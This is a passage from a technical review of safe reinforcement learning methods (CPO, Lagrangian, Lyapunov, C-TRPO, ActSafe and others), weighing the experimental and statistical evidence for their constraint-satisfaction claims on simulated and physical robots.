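In the 2019 experiments, the Lyapunov methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method hovered around it. But on the circle task with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward than they did, though it violated the constraint more often. With PPO, it did about as well as the Lyapunov methods on both measures. Of the two Lyapunov methods, a-projection often learned faster and had fewer violations than θ-projection.

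### Rivals and tuning

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust-region updates and line search. The primal-dual method usually ended training within the limit, so CPO's advantage was mainly in the policies it produced during training. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero kept the point robot within its limit throughout training, but it could greatly reduce the reward. They tried only two learning rates for the multiplier, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

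The "CPO" in the 2019 Lyapunov paper is a PPO-based version without a line search, identical to the paper's own θ-projection. Chow and colleagues chose it to save computation and make the methods easier to compare, but leaving out the line search could make CPO look less safe than it was.

For each algorithm, they also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and reported the best setting as judged by return and constraint satisfaction. This gave every method the same opportunity. But if they chose the settings using the same runs they reported, the reported costs may be lower than the true costs, for the same reason that CPO's search favors policies whose costs it underestimates. For example, if 20 settings all had a true cost of 28 and their ten-run averages had a standard error of 3.2, the lowest average would typically be about 22.

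### Costs that stayed above the limit

The clearest negative result comes from the robot navigation task in the 2019 paper. A simulated robot with a laser range sensor drives to a goal 5 to 10 meters away. Its cost depends on how fast it is moving when it hits something, so it may brush against a wall but shouldn't ram it. The limit was 100. (The formula in the appendix divides the cost by the 100 steps of an episode, which would make a total of 100 impossible at ordinary speeds, so the plotted cost presumably uses another scale.)

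Over 50 runs, every algorithm converged to a cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and the randomness of the task, and add that the limit may have been too strict. Either the constrained methods failed to find a policy that met the limit, or no such policy existed and they lacked the feasible starting policy that their theory requires. In both cases, the experiment does not support the claim that every intermediate policy is safe.

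Chow and colleagues' robot navigation results support a claim about relative safety. A trip counted as successful if the robot reached its goal before using up its collision budget. The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the unconstrained and Lagrangian ones. They kept this advantage on harder trips in a larger simulated building, with goals up to 15 meters away, although every method did worse as the distance grew.

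Bharadhwaj and colleagues also recorded failures that their theory was meant to prevent. They tested CSC, the method with a deliberately pessimistic safety critic, on five simulated tasks with four training runs each. In two tasks, a point robot and a car had to avoid traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one task and without moving it out of bounds in the other. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already keep it standing. The limit on the failure rate was 0.03 according to the main text but 0.05 according to the appendix with the full results.

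CSC reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. The most relevant of these methods also used a safety critic, but it estimated the critic's uncertainty with an ensemble of 20 networks, whereas CSC trains its critic to overestimate risk. That method and CPO both eventually came close to zero failures, but CSC did so much sooner.

Even with the failure-rate limit set to zero, there were "quite a few failures". Bharadhwaj and colleagues blame the critic's early errors, and add that an agent can't learn from a failure signal without failing a few times. After about 500 episodes, the average failure rate fell below the limit (a rate can't fall below zero, so this must refer to the higher limits). An agent that failed in one episode in ten until then would have failed 50 times, which is harmless in a simulator, but 50 falls might break a physical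 walking robot.

In a further test, each method received 1,000 examples of safe and unsafe states before training on the car task. Failures decreased for every method, especially CSC. This is a practical way to avoid some early failures, although someone has to collect and label the examples.

### What "2–20 times" more efficient means

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on the physical surgical robot, and compared it with five earlier methods. Their main result is that Recovery RL traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and three times more efficiently on the physical robot.

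The measure behind this comparison is the number of task successes divided by the number of violations. It prevents a robot from scoring well by standing still, since a robot that never succeeds has a ratio of zero. But the ratio doesn't determine how many violations there were. In this invented example, all three methods are ten times as efficient as the baseline:

| | Successes | Violations | Successes per violation |
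|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Method A | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Method B | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Method C | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

Method A is safer than the baseline, Method B is equally safe but more capable, and Method C has five times as many violations. Method C may be the best choice for a robot that bumps into soft obstacles, but the violations matter much more than the ratio if the robot could injure someone. A safety claim therefore needs the two counts and the number of episodes as well as the ratio.

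The ratio is also unstable when violations are rare. One more violation would halve Method A's score but reduce Method C's by only 2%, so a twentyfold advantage could depend on a few violations.

Comparing Recovery RL with the strongest competing method on each task is a demanding test, but Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned Recovery RL's settings to maximize this ratio. A full account of the harm would also include the violations in the data collected before training.

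### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a trained policy completes 100 test episodes without a failure. If it fails independently with probability p in each episode, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is 0.0295. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3%. The main CSC experiments use the same limit, so 100 episodes without a failure would barely be enough to show that one policy met it. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes would pass the same test about nine times out of ten, so passing is little evidence that a policy never fails.

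The policy keeps changing during training, so 100 failure-free episodes limit only the average failure rate of the policies involved. One of them could be much more dangerous than the rest.

More episodes from one trained policy also reveal nothing about the next training run, which may produce a different policy. For that, the sample size is the number of runs. Even if every run had met its limit, the share of future runs that fail could be large:

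| Experiment | Training runs | 95% upper limit on the share of runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| CSC | 4 | 53% |
| CPO, point robot | 5 | 45% |
| CPO, ant and humanoid | 10 | 26% |
| Lyapunov methods, simulated robots | 10 | 26% |
| Lyapunov methods, grid | 20 | 14% |

These percentages mean only that four successful runs can't rule out that half of CSC's runs would fail. A few runs can show that one method has a lower average cost than another if the difference is large compared with the variation between runs, but far more runs are needed to show that a bad run is rare.

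The same arithmetic applies to the physical test in the 2019 Lyapunov paper. Chow and colleagues put an a-projection policy on a Fetch, a wheeled robot, and had it drive 500 meters through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It made each of 12 trips five times. They report that it reliably avoided fixed obstacles and people, and sometimes stayed put when it couldn't find a clear path. It also wobbled, which it hadn't done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

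This is good evidence that the policy could work outside the simulator. But even if none of the 60 trips involved a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate would be 4.9% per trip, assuming the repetitions were independent. If the robot did the same thing every time it repeated a trip, there were only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 22%.

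## Experiments that isolate one approximation at a time

When a trained policy exceeds its cost limit, the cause could be any of the approximations that make the implementation differ from the algorithm in the proof. Finding out which requires changing one approximation, holding the rest fixed and measuring the true cost of the resulting policies. The best-known evidence against CPO comes from a benchmark that wasn't designed to isolate approximations this way, although later papers often cite it as if it had identified the cause.

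### CPO's failure on Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019 in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo each have to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among obstacles. The three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities combine to give 18 constrained tasks. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. The experiments set a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost per episode.

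Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two primal-dual methods: TRPO-Lagrangian, which makes trust-region updates like CPO's, and PPO-Lagrangian, which uses PPO. They divided each method's final excess over the cost limit by that of an unconstrained PPO agent. Averaged over the 18 tasks, this ratio was 0.593 for CPO, 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a task where unconstrained PPO had a cost of 85, a ratio of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 61. CPO also earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method, as expected of an agent that takes more risks.

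This was a surprise, because the primal-dual method had been less reliable than CPO in the original CPO paper. Achiam was an author of both papers, so a careless replication seems unlikely. Ray and colleagues inferred that these tasks were harder than the earlier ones and that approximation errors prevented CPO from meeting the limits, but they didn't vary any of the approximations to check.

The comparison narrows the possibilities because CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian used networks of the same size, the same batch sizes and the same cost limit. They differ mainly in how they set the weight on cost. CPO calculates it from scratch at each update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries it over and keeps raising it while the measured cost is above the limit. The same estimation error can therefore do lasting damage in CPO but only temporary damage in TRPO-Lagrangian.

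Suppose each CPO update is sized to remove all the cost above the limit, but also adds 0.5 that the surrogate doesn't include. With an accurate cost gradient, the cost settles 0.5 above the limit. If the gradient estimate is ten times too large, each update removes only a tenth of the excess, and the cost settles 5 above the limit. In either case, TRPO-Lagrangian would raise its multiplier until the excess disappeared. This would explain the results, but nobody has shown that it happened.

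Sampling error in the cost return is a less convincing explanation. Each batch held 30 episodes for the point robot and the car and 60 for Doggo, yet CPO scored 0.35 on the point robot, 0.36 on the car and 1.07 on Doggo. Twice as many episodes clearly weren't enough for Doggo, though it is also much harder to control, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

### Four diagnoses of the same failure

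Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), reports the same experiments with a more specific diagnosis. CPO appeared to have constrained its surrogate cost correctly, so Achiam surmises that the surrogate was a poor approximation of the true cost. If so, errors in the linear approximation and the conjugate gradient method probably contributed little, because they would have shown up as violations of the surrogate constraint. The remaining possible causes are the old policy's states, the critic and the batch. But the published curves show only return and cost, so readers can't compare the surrogate's predictions with the actual cost.

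Other researchers blame different steps. Yang and colleagues, who introduced CUP, blame the convex approximations, which replace the cost with a straight line and the trust region with an ellipsoid. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) points to errors in estimating the gradient and the matrix H. Gao and colleagues blame critics that underestimate cost.

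Yang and colleagues' own results are awkward for their explanation. These are the average costs late in training, over ten runs per task:

| Task | Limit | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 120.8 | 131.1 | 112.5 |
| Hopper | 83 | 76.6 | 40.4 | 83.3 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 42.1 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 26.1 | 18.2 | 22.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 43.6 | 53.8 | 41.2 |

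CPO exceeded the limit on three of the five tasks, but so did TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses neither the linear approximation nor the ellipsoidal trust region, exceeded it on four tasks (one only slightly) and did worse than CPO on Swimmer. CUP met every limit, but it both avoids the convex approximations and differs from CPO in its surrogate, projection and multiplier, so we can't tell from its success which difference mattered.

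Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, found that whether CPO met the safety limit depended on the kind of cost. They trained each method five times on two Safety Gym tasks that allowed at most 10% of steps to be dangerous. CPO's average rates were 13.2% and 16.7%. The Lagrangian methods were closer to the limit, at 9.8% to 12.3%, although only one of their four averages was below it. On three walking tasks with a speed limit of 1.5, CPO stayed within the limit on all three, with speeds of 1.32 to 1.44, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on two and PPO-Lagrangian on one.

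A robot's speed is informative at every step, but a collision cost is zero until a collision occurs. One would expect the contrast if CPO suffers from noisy or poorly fitted cost estimates. However, the robots and tasks changed along with the cost, and Ma and colleagues describe the speed limit as the easier constraint.

*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) reports that CPO missed the limit in "all four tasks" and attributes this to approximation errors. The paper names five tasks, two of which are circle tasks like those in the original CPO paper, so CPO must have failed on at least one circle task. This weakens the idea that CPO failed only because Safety Gym was harder. The paper adds no evidence that approximation errors were the cause, since it takes that explanation from Ray and colleagues.

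### Tuning and infeasible starting policies

Poor tuning could produce the same results. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand, ran three training runs per task, and warned that their results might not show any algorithm at its best. They also left out cost shaping. In the original CPO paper, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without cost shaping, so the omission probably doesn't explain violations this large, but it may have contributed.

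It is more troubling that two versions of CPO failed in opposite ways. On Safety Gym's point-robot tasks, CPO earned as much reward as unconstrained PPO but broke the limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, on a similar task with the same limit, CPO stayed within the limit but hardly did the task. An approximation that both versions share can't easily explain both failures, so settings or details of the code must matter a great deal.

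In ordinary reinforcement learning, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of PPO's advantage in reward over TRPO comes from "code-level optimizations", which are additions that appear only in a program or as minor details in a paper. It also found that these additions fundamentally change how the methods work. In constrained learning, the unit mismatch in OmniSafe's CPO code is an implementation detail that could matter more than the approximations in the CPO paper.

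Infeasible starting policies can explain violations early in training, but they are a weaker explanation for the final violations. Yang and colleagues note that CPO and PCPO started from infeasible policies on two Safety Gym tasks, and Proposition 2 doesn't bound how long CPO can take to recover. But Safety Gym training lasted about 330 updates for the point robot and the car, and about 1,670 for Doggo. The Lagrangian methods, which also have no guarantee of a feasible start, reduced their costs in that time, so something else must have stopped CPO from recovering.

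The Lagrangian results also show that the limit of 25 was attainable. But for Doggo, the Lagrangian methods met the limit but got almost no return, so they didn't show that a policy could meet it and still do the task.

### Discounted and undiscounted costs

CPO's theory limits a discounted cost, while Safety Gym counts every violation in full. At γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs a cost on 2.5% of its steps has an undiscounted cost of 25 per episode and a discounted cost of 2.5. A program that compared the discounted cost with a limit of 25 would accept policies with an undiscounted cost of 250 per episode.

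An error that large would leave the constraint inactive on most of the tasks, and CPO would behave like an unconstrained algorithm. But on the point-robot and car tasks, CPO's excess cost was about a third of unconstrained PPO's. So this simple version of the mismatch can't explain those results.

In a subtler and more plausible version, a program measures the current cost over whole episodes but uses a discounted critic to predict how an update will change it. If an update makes the robot unsafe on an extra 1% of steps, the cost rises by 10 per episode, but the critic predicts a rise of 1. The program would then allow increases ten times too large when the cost is below the limit, and require larger corrections than necessary when it is above. The cost should therefore swing back and forth across the limit instead of staying above it.

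Discounting could cause a lasting violation when the harm comes long after the action that leads to it. The critic gives almost no weight to a collision 300 steps away, so the gradient does little to discourage the action. TRPO-Lagrangian can raise its multiplier when such collisions occur, but a larger multiplier doesn't help much if the collisions barely affect the gradient.

Before training, Ma and colleagues converted their 10% limit on the rate of danger into a discounted limit of 10. The conversion, 0.1/(1 − γ) with γ = 0.99, is exact for an endless episode with a constant rate of danger. CPO still exceeded the 10% rate, and its estimated discounted cost was above 10 in more states than TRPO-Lagrangian's, which was above 10 in about half of them. The mismatch between discounted and undiscounted costs therefore can't fully explain the violations in these experiments. Measuring its contribution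 would require training the same algorithm with several discount factors, converting the limit each time, and comparing the undiscounted costs.

### Gradients, critics and trust regions in ordinary reinforcement learning

The most direct measurements of approximation error come from studies of reward. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested whether policy gradient methods behave as their theory predicts. Gradients estimated from a batch correlated poorly with the "true" gradient, critics failed to fit the true value function, and the surrogate objective didn't match the true reward landscape. The algorithms still learned to earn reward, so a method can work even when its theoretical explanation doesn't hold.

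*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) goes further by changing one component of the basic policy gradient method, which has no trust region. TRPO and PPO train their critics for more steps per round than this method does. Training the basic method's critic for more steps improved performance, while the paper found no clear correlation between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. This is good causal evidence that the critic's accuracy matters for reward.

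Much of this should carry over to CPO, which estimates its cost gradient from the same batch and by the same technique as its reward gradient. The cost gradient estimate may well be worse than the reward gradient estimate. Safety Gym's rewards are dense, so nearly every step provides some information about the task, but a policy at the cost limit incurs a cost on only 750 of the 30,000 steps in a batch, and many of those will be consecutive steps in the same hazard.

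These studies measured reward, however. While a noisy reward gradient slows learning, a noisy cost gradient can make the program accept an unsafe step, because the constraint depends on the size of the predicted change in cost as well as its direction. The finding about trust regions also concerns improvement in reward, so it doesn't show how tightly a constrained method must limit its steps to control cost.

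*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which concerns learning from stored data, makes a similar distinction for critics. A reward critic that gets every value wrong can still lead to the right choice if it ranks the actions correctly. But if a cost critic underestimates the cost of every action, it can let an unsafe one pass even when its ranking is correct.

The effect of a critic's underestimate depends on the algorithm. A safety filter compares the critic's score directly with a threshold, so an underestimate of 5 in every state makes the filter too permissive by 5. CPO takes the current cost from observed episodes and uses the critic only for advantages, where a constant error cancels out. CPO is vulnerable when the error is uneven, for example when the critic underestimates the cost of the shortcut but not of the detour.

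### Measured errors in cost critics

Gao and colleagues measured the bias of cost critics during training. They took the critics of CPO and PID Lagrangian (Stooke and colleagues' controller-based method) and compared their estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the same policy. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in all the environments shown.

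Their explanation is the same selection effect that distorts CPO's search for an update, in which an optimizer looking for low costs favors estimates that are too low. This describes Q-learning well, because Q-learning always uses the lowest estimate among the available actions. CPO's critic evaluates the current policy instead of taking a minimum over actions, so the argument applies to CPO only indirectly, through a policy that has moved toward actions with underestimated costs.

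To correct the bias, Gao and colleagues store previously visited unsafe states and add an extra cost in states that resemble them. The extra cost rises when the critic's estimates are too low and falls when they are too high. The corrected algorithm had far fewer violations and about the same reward. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the bias. An extra cost near known hazards, like Achiam and colleagues' shaped cost, would make the agent more careful even if the original critic were perfect. A cleaner test would replace the learned critic's estimates with averages from simulated episodes, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the violations disappeared.

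*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) comes closer to varying the critic's error directly. It uses a small example to compare how errors in the action-values affect different methods, and finds its own method more robust than both CPO and a Lyapunov method by Chow and colleagues. The same error can evidently harm one algorithm more than another, but a small example can't show how much of the violation on a robot task comes from the critic.

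Cost estimates aren't always too low. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains teams of agents inside a learned model of their environment and compares the model's predicted cost with the realized cost over the first million interactions. For a simulated ant with a velocity cost, the model correctly predicted zero cost until the agents began to incur costs, at around 400,000 interactions in one version, and its predictions reflected the change.

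These comparisons are averages over training batches, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If one state in 100 has a cost of 1 and the model predicts 0.01 everywhere, the average is correct, but the predictions are useless for avoiding the dangerous state. The paper acknowledges that the test doesn't cover its other setting, a combat game where the cost is the rare and irreversible loss of a unit. In that game, removing the cost critic and the multiplier together led to two or three more casualties in one scenario. This shows that the safety mechanism works as a whole, but not what either part contributes.

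Critics meant to estimate the chance of failure may also produce scores that aren't probabilities. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *EigenSafe* that common safety critics learn a substitute, such as a worst-case margin, that isn't calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe. That probability also depends on the time horizon. A robot with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. With no time limit, it is certain to fail from any starting state, so the probability no longer distinguishes safe states from dangerous ones. A calibration test therefore has to compare predictions with outcomes over a fixed horizon.

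### Changing only the multiplier's update

The PID Lagrangian experiments, which Achiam includes in the thesis, provide the clearest causal evidence about the measured cost. Stooke and colleagues only add their two terms to the standard multiplier update, and they compare the result with the standard update, using PPO as the underlying algorithm in both cases.

On a Safety Gym task where the Doggo robot presses buttons, with a cost limit of 200, the standard method's cost kept swinging above and below the limit. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so it kept rising until the cost had fallen back to the limit. By then the multiplier was too high, and the cost fell too far. The modified update damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations. It was also less sensitive to tuning when the settings of both updates were varied on several tasks.

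This result links a substantial share of the violations in a deep Lagrangian method to unfinished optimization. The multiplier and the policy were still adjusting to each other, and changing how the multiplier was updated was enough to reduce the violations. The result doesn't transfer to CPO, which doesn't carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. It is relevant to critic bias, though, because Gao and colleagues found that costs were underestimated in PID Lagrangian too. If a method can bring its measured cost close to the limit despite a biased critic, the bias alone doesn't make lasting violations inevitable.

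For CPO, the closest experiment of this kind is the original paper's comparison of different mixtures of observed costs and critic predictions. It is evidence that the cost-advantage estimator affects safety, but it doesn't separate the critic's bias from the noise in the observed costs.

Linearization has the weakest support of the usual explanations. It never changes alone in the comparisons by Ray, Ma, Yang and their colleagues, and Achiam's observation that CPO satisfied its surrogate constraint is evidence against it. The effect of batch size is almost as uncertain, because the only comparison of batch sizes in Safety Gym is between different robots. A direct test of linearization would start from saved policies and solve the same surrogate problem with and without linearization, using the same batch and critic. Running both new policies for enough episodes would show how much of the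 excess cost linearization caused.

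## Guarantees proven for estimated quantities

The proofs behind CPO and safe policy iteration assume exact costs, and experiments haven't settled which approximation does the most harm in practice. Other proofs account for estimation error, so their guarantees hold with a stated probability for an algorithm that has only samples. These guarantees either cover only a finished policy or rest on assumptions that deep networks don't satisfy.

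### Testing a policy before release

High-confidence policy improvement splits the data into two parts. It trains a candidate policy on the first part, by any method, and uses the second part only to test it. If an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost is within the limit, the designer releases it. Otherwise the old policy, called the baseline, stays in use. Researchers call algorithms of this kind Seldonian. The designer chooses a constraint and a probability δ, and the algorithm has at most a probability δ of returning a policy that violates the constraint.

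The simplest bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) derives for such a test. If n independent episodes have costs between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean cost is at most

sample mean + (b − a)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 episodes, costs between 0 and 100, and 95% confidence, the margin is 100 × √(3.00/2,000), or about 3.9. With a limit of 25, the candidate passes if its average cost in the test is at most 21.1. A margin of 1 would take about 15,000 episodes.

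The bound holds for any distribution of costs within the range, including one with rare disasters, but the margin is proportional to the width of the range. The cost of a Safety Gym episode can reach 1,000, which raises the margin to 39. A policy with no cost in 1,000 test episodes would then fail the test for a limit of 25, and it would need about 2,400 such episodes to pass.

Student's t-test uses the observed spread of the costs instead of their range. With a standard deviation of 20, its margin for 1,000 episodes is only about 1. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which requires a policy to pass a separate test for each of several reward functions, uses the t-test in all its experiments. It calls the test approximate because the test assumes normally distributed mean returns. Rare disasters break that assumption. A policy that costs 100 in 2% of episodes and nothing in the rest exceeds a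 limit of 1 on average cost, but a test of 100 episodes has a 13% chance of containing no disaster and passing the policy, more than the 5% error rate the test is supposed to allow.

Choosing the best of several candidate policies also lowers the confidence of the guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a procedure that mixes the trained policy with the baseline in 11 different proportions, tests every mixture on the same data and returns the one with the best bound. The best result tends to be a lucky one, so a bound that holds with 95% confidence for each mixture isn't guaranteed to hold with 95% confidence for the one selected. Dividing δ by 11 restores the guarantee but raises Hoeffding's margin from 3.9 to 5.2. The same paper found that a confidence level of zero gave the best average return but was "strongly unsafe" on small datasets.

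Importance sampling can test the candidate without running it. It uses episodes from the baseline and weights each one by how much more likely the candidate is to take the same actions. This works best for short episodes and small changes. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take the chosen action at each of ten steps, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A cost of 100 then counts as 102,400, and Hoeffding's margin grows to about 4,000.

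Replacing a table with a deep network doesn't weaken the test, because it depends only on the episode costs. But the test certifies only one fixed policy, in the environment that produced the test data. It doesn't cover the policies the agent ran while learning or, without importance sampling, the risk of running the test itself. A designer could test every intermediate policy. For 500 updates and 95% confidence overall, each test would need δ = 0.0001 and have a margin of 6.8 with 1,000 episodes. The tests alone would take 500,000 episodes, while training in the *CSPO* experiments took ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

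### Log barriers with a calculated step size

To cover exploration, a method has to limit each update in a way that allows for estimation error. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a log barrier like IPO's and a step size calculated from the data. Their method, LB-SGD, limits the length of each step to

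α/(2θ + √(αM)).

Here α is a cautious estimate of the margin between the current cost and its limit, θ is a cautious estimate of how fast the cost rises along the step, and M bounds how quickly that rate can change. A step of this length uses at most half the margin.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the measured cost is 20, with a possible error of up to 1, so α = 4. If θ = 2 and M = 1, the step can be at most 0.67 long. The cost then rises by at most 0.67 × 2 + ½ × 0.67² ≈ 1.6, which is less than half of α. The designer can choose the confidence level so that this holds for every update with, say, 95% probability.

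The theorem requires a safe starting point, a known value of M and unbiased measurements of the cost. It also requires that, near the limit, some direction always leads away from the constraint at a minimum rate. Even then, the method is very sensitive to noise because the barrier's gradient is divided by the gap between the cost and its limit. If the true gap is 1 but the estimate is 0.5, the gradient doubles.

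*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) applies LB-SGD to CMDPs. The paper proves that, with high probability, every policy during training is feasible and the last one is nearly optimal, apart from an error that depends on what the policy class can represent. The agent learns from ordinary episodes, without needing a simulator that can start from any state.

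The sample requirements are very large. The number of episodes per update grows as the inverse fourth power of the remaining room, so halving the room requires 16 times as many. The total for the whole run grows as 1/ε⁶ in the target error ε. With one constraint, it also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)²², which is 10⁴⁴ at γ = 0.99. This total is an upper bound and may be very loose, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether its size comes from their analysis or from safe exploration itself. Even estimating one discounted cost to within 1 with 95% confidence requires about 74,000 episodes at γ = 0.99 under their concentration bound.

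A deep network makes M hard to supply. In their proof,

M = (M_g² + M_h)/(1−γ)²,

where M_g and M_h bound the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of an action with respect to the policy's parameters. With several layers, the derivatives for one layer grow with the weights in the others, so there is no finite bound unless the designer limits the weights. Even if both bounds were 1, M would be 20,000 at γ = 0.99, and the step in the example would shrink from 0.67 to 0.014.

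The optimality result, unlike the safety result, requires a further condition. Neural networks with a softmax output (the usual way to turn scores into action probabilities) violate this condition as the policy becomes deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD only on a grid world with a softmax policy. It explored safely, as did IPO and a primal-dual method after their step sizes were tuned by hand.

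### C-TRPO: a trust region of safe policies

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, change the shape of the trust region. CPO cuts its trust region off at the cost limit. Their method, C-TRPO, instead adds a term to the KL divergence:

D_C = D_KL + β·D_φ.

The term D_φ measures how much of the room under the limit an update would use. In the theory, it rises to infinity at the limit, so for any finite δ the region D_C ≤ δ contains only feasible policies. An agent that starts from a feasible policy and solves each update exactly therefore never violates the constraint.

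D_φ depends on the new policy's true cost, which is unknown until the agent runs it. C-TRPO replaces it with the same surrogate as CPO, the estimated current cost plus a predicted change. If x₀ is the estimated room and A the predicted rise in cost, the version in the experiments is

D_φ = A − (x₀ − A)·ln(x₀/(x₀ − A)).

With a limit of 25, an estimated cost of 20, β = 1 and δ = 0.01, one C-TRPO update may raise the predicted cost by at most 0.31. At an estimated cost of 24.9, it may raise it by at most 0.04. CPO would let the cost rise to the limit if the KL constraint permitted it, so C-TRPO approaches the limit more gradually.

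This formula differs from the theory because it swaps the old and new policies in the divergence. As A approaches x₀, D_φ approaches x₀ instead of infinity. With the settings above, the barrier therefore stops restraining updates once the room is below 0.01. This has little practical effect because the program still rejects any step whose predicted cost exceeds the limit.

Errors in the cost estimate matter more. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the true cost is 27, but the batch average is 22. The program calculates that the policy is 3 below the limit and builds a trust region in which predicted costs stay below 22.3. This region is meant to contain only safe policies, but their true costs may all be close to 27, which is above the limit.

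C-TRPO's bound on the next policy's cost doesn't solve this problem. It has the same form as CPO's, with δ reduced by β·D_φ, and also assumes exact costs and advantages. If an update leaves the predicted cost unchanged, D_φ is zero and the slack is as large as CPO's.

A stronger theorem guarantees that training never leaves the safe set, but it assumes a continuous process of infinitely small updates, exact gradients, and a parametrization that can represent every policy. Milosevic and colleagues infer that C-TRPO will stay safe if δ is small and the estimates are accurate enough, but they don't say how small or how accurate. They acknowledge that they haven't analyzed the divergence's finite-sample properties.

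When the estimated cost exceeds the limit, D_φ is undefined and C-TRPO starts a recovery phase like CPO's, but continues it until the estimate falls to 80% of the limit (20 for a limit of 25). If the trust regions contained only safe policies, C-TRPO would need recovery only after an unsafe start. Milosevic and colleagues explain that approximation errors can also make the policy unsafe, which contradicts their abstract's claim of "guaranteeing constraint satisfaction throughout training" for the algorithm as implemented.

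The C-TRPO experiments measure cost regret, the sum of the amounts by which successive policies exceed the limit, which would be zero if every policy were feasible. On eight simulated tasks, C-TRPO had less regret than CPO and about as much as PCPO. P3O had even less regret but also earned less reward. C-TRPO without the 80% rule still had less regret than CPO with the rule, so the new trust region seems to help.

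They also ran one of the few experiments that vary estimation error directly. They added random noise to the cost critic's estimates on a task where a four-legged robot has to limit its speed, and the regret rose with the amount of noise. This shows that critic errors can cause violations in C-TRPO, but the experiment used one task and artificial noise, so it can't tell us how many violations ordinary training errors cause.

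### Central Path PPO

Barrier methods follow a "central path", the sequence of best policies as the barrier gradually weakens. The continuous version of C-TRPO follows such a path, and C3PO (Central Path PPO) uses its early penalty to imitate that path. But C3PO has no finite-sample safety theorem. Its exact-penalty theorem assumes exact advantages, and its penalty matches C-TRPO's barrier only for updates that raise the predicted cost without exceeding the limit.

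C3PO allows unsafe policies during training, and Milosevic and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees to future work. They nevertheless write that it "exhibits strict feasibility during training". Its average cost finished above the limit of 25 on two tasks, at 53 and 38. C-TRPO's costs on those tasks were 34 and 23.

### ActSafe and CERL: safety under every plausible model

Model-based methods learn how the environment responds to actions, and can then predict a policy's cost without running the policy. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that predicts the next state with error bars. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie within the error bars for every state and action, after every episode. ActSafe calculates a policy's cost under the worst dynamics within the error bars. If the true dynamics also lie within the error bars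 and this worst-case cost is within the limit, then the true cost is within the limit too.

The agent explores by choosing, among the policies known to be safe, one that visits states where the model is most uncertain. The new data narrow the error bars, which lets ActSafe certify more policies. According to Theorem 4.8, all the policies it runs meet the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee covers exploration, unlike a test before release.

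The theorem assumes a known cost function, a set of safe starting policies and Gaussian noise. The dynamics must also be smooth, meaning that similar states and actions lead to similar next states, and belong to a class of functions that the designer specifies in advance. For this class, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives predictions with error bars) is calibrated. These assumptions fit a swinging pendulum well but are less suited to a robot that bumps into things, because its velocity changes abruptly on impact.

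The safety guarantee applies from the first episode, but finding a nearly optimal policy may take many episodes. The number sufficient to find one grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode. Doubling T therefore multiplies this number by at least 64, and for episodes of 1,000 steps, T⁶ is 10¹⁸.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks called world models, which compress the images into an internal state and predict how it will change. They use the differences between the networks' predictions instead of calibrated error bars, but the networks can all make the same error, as they can in the ensemble of Jeddi and colleagues.

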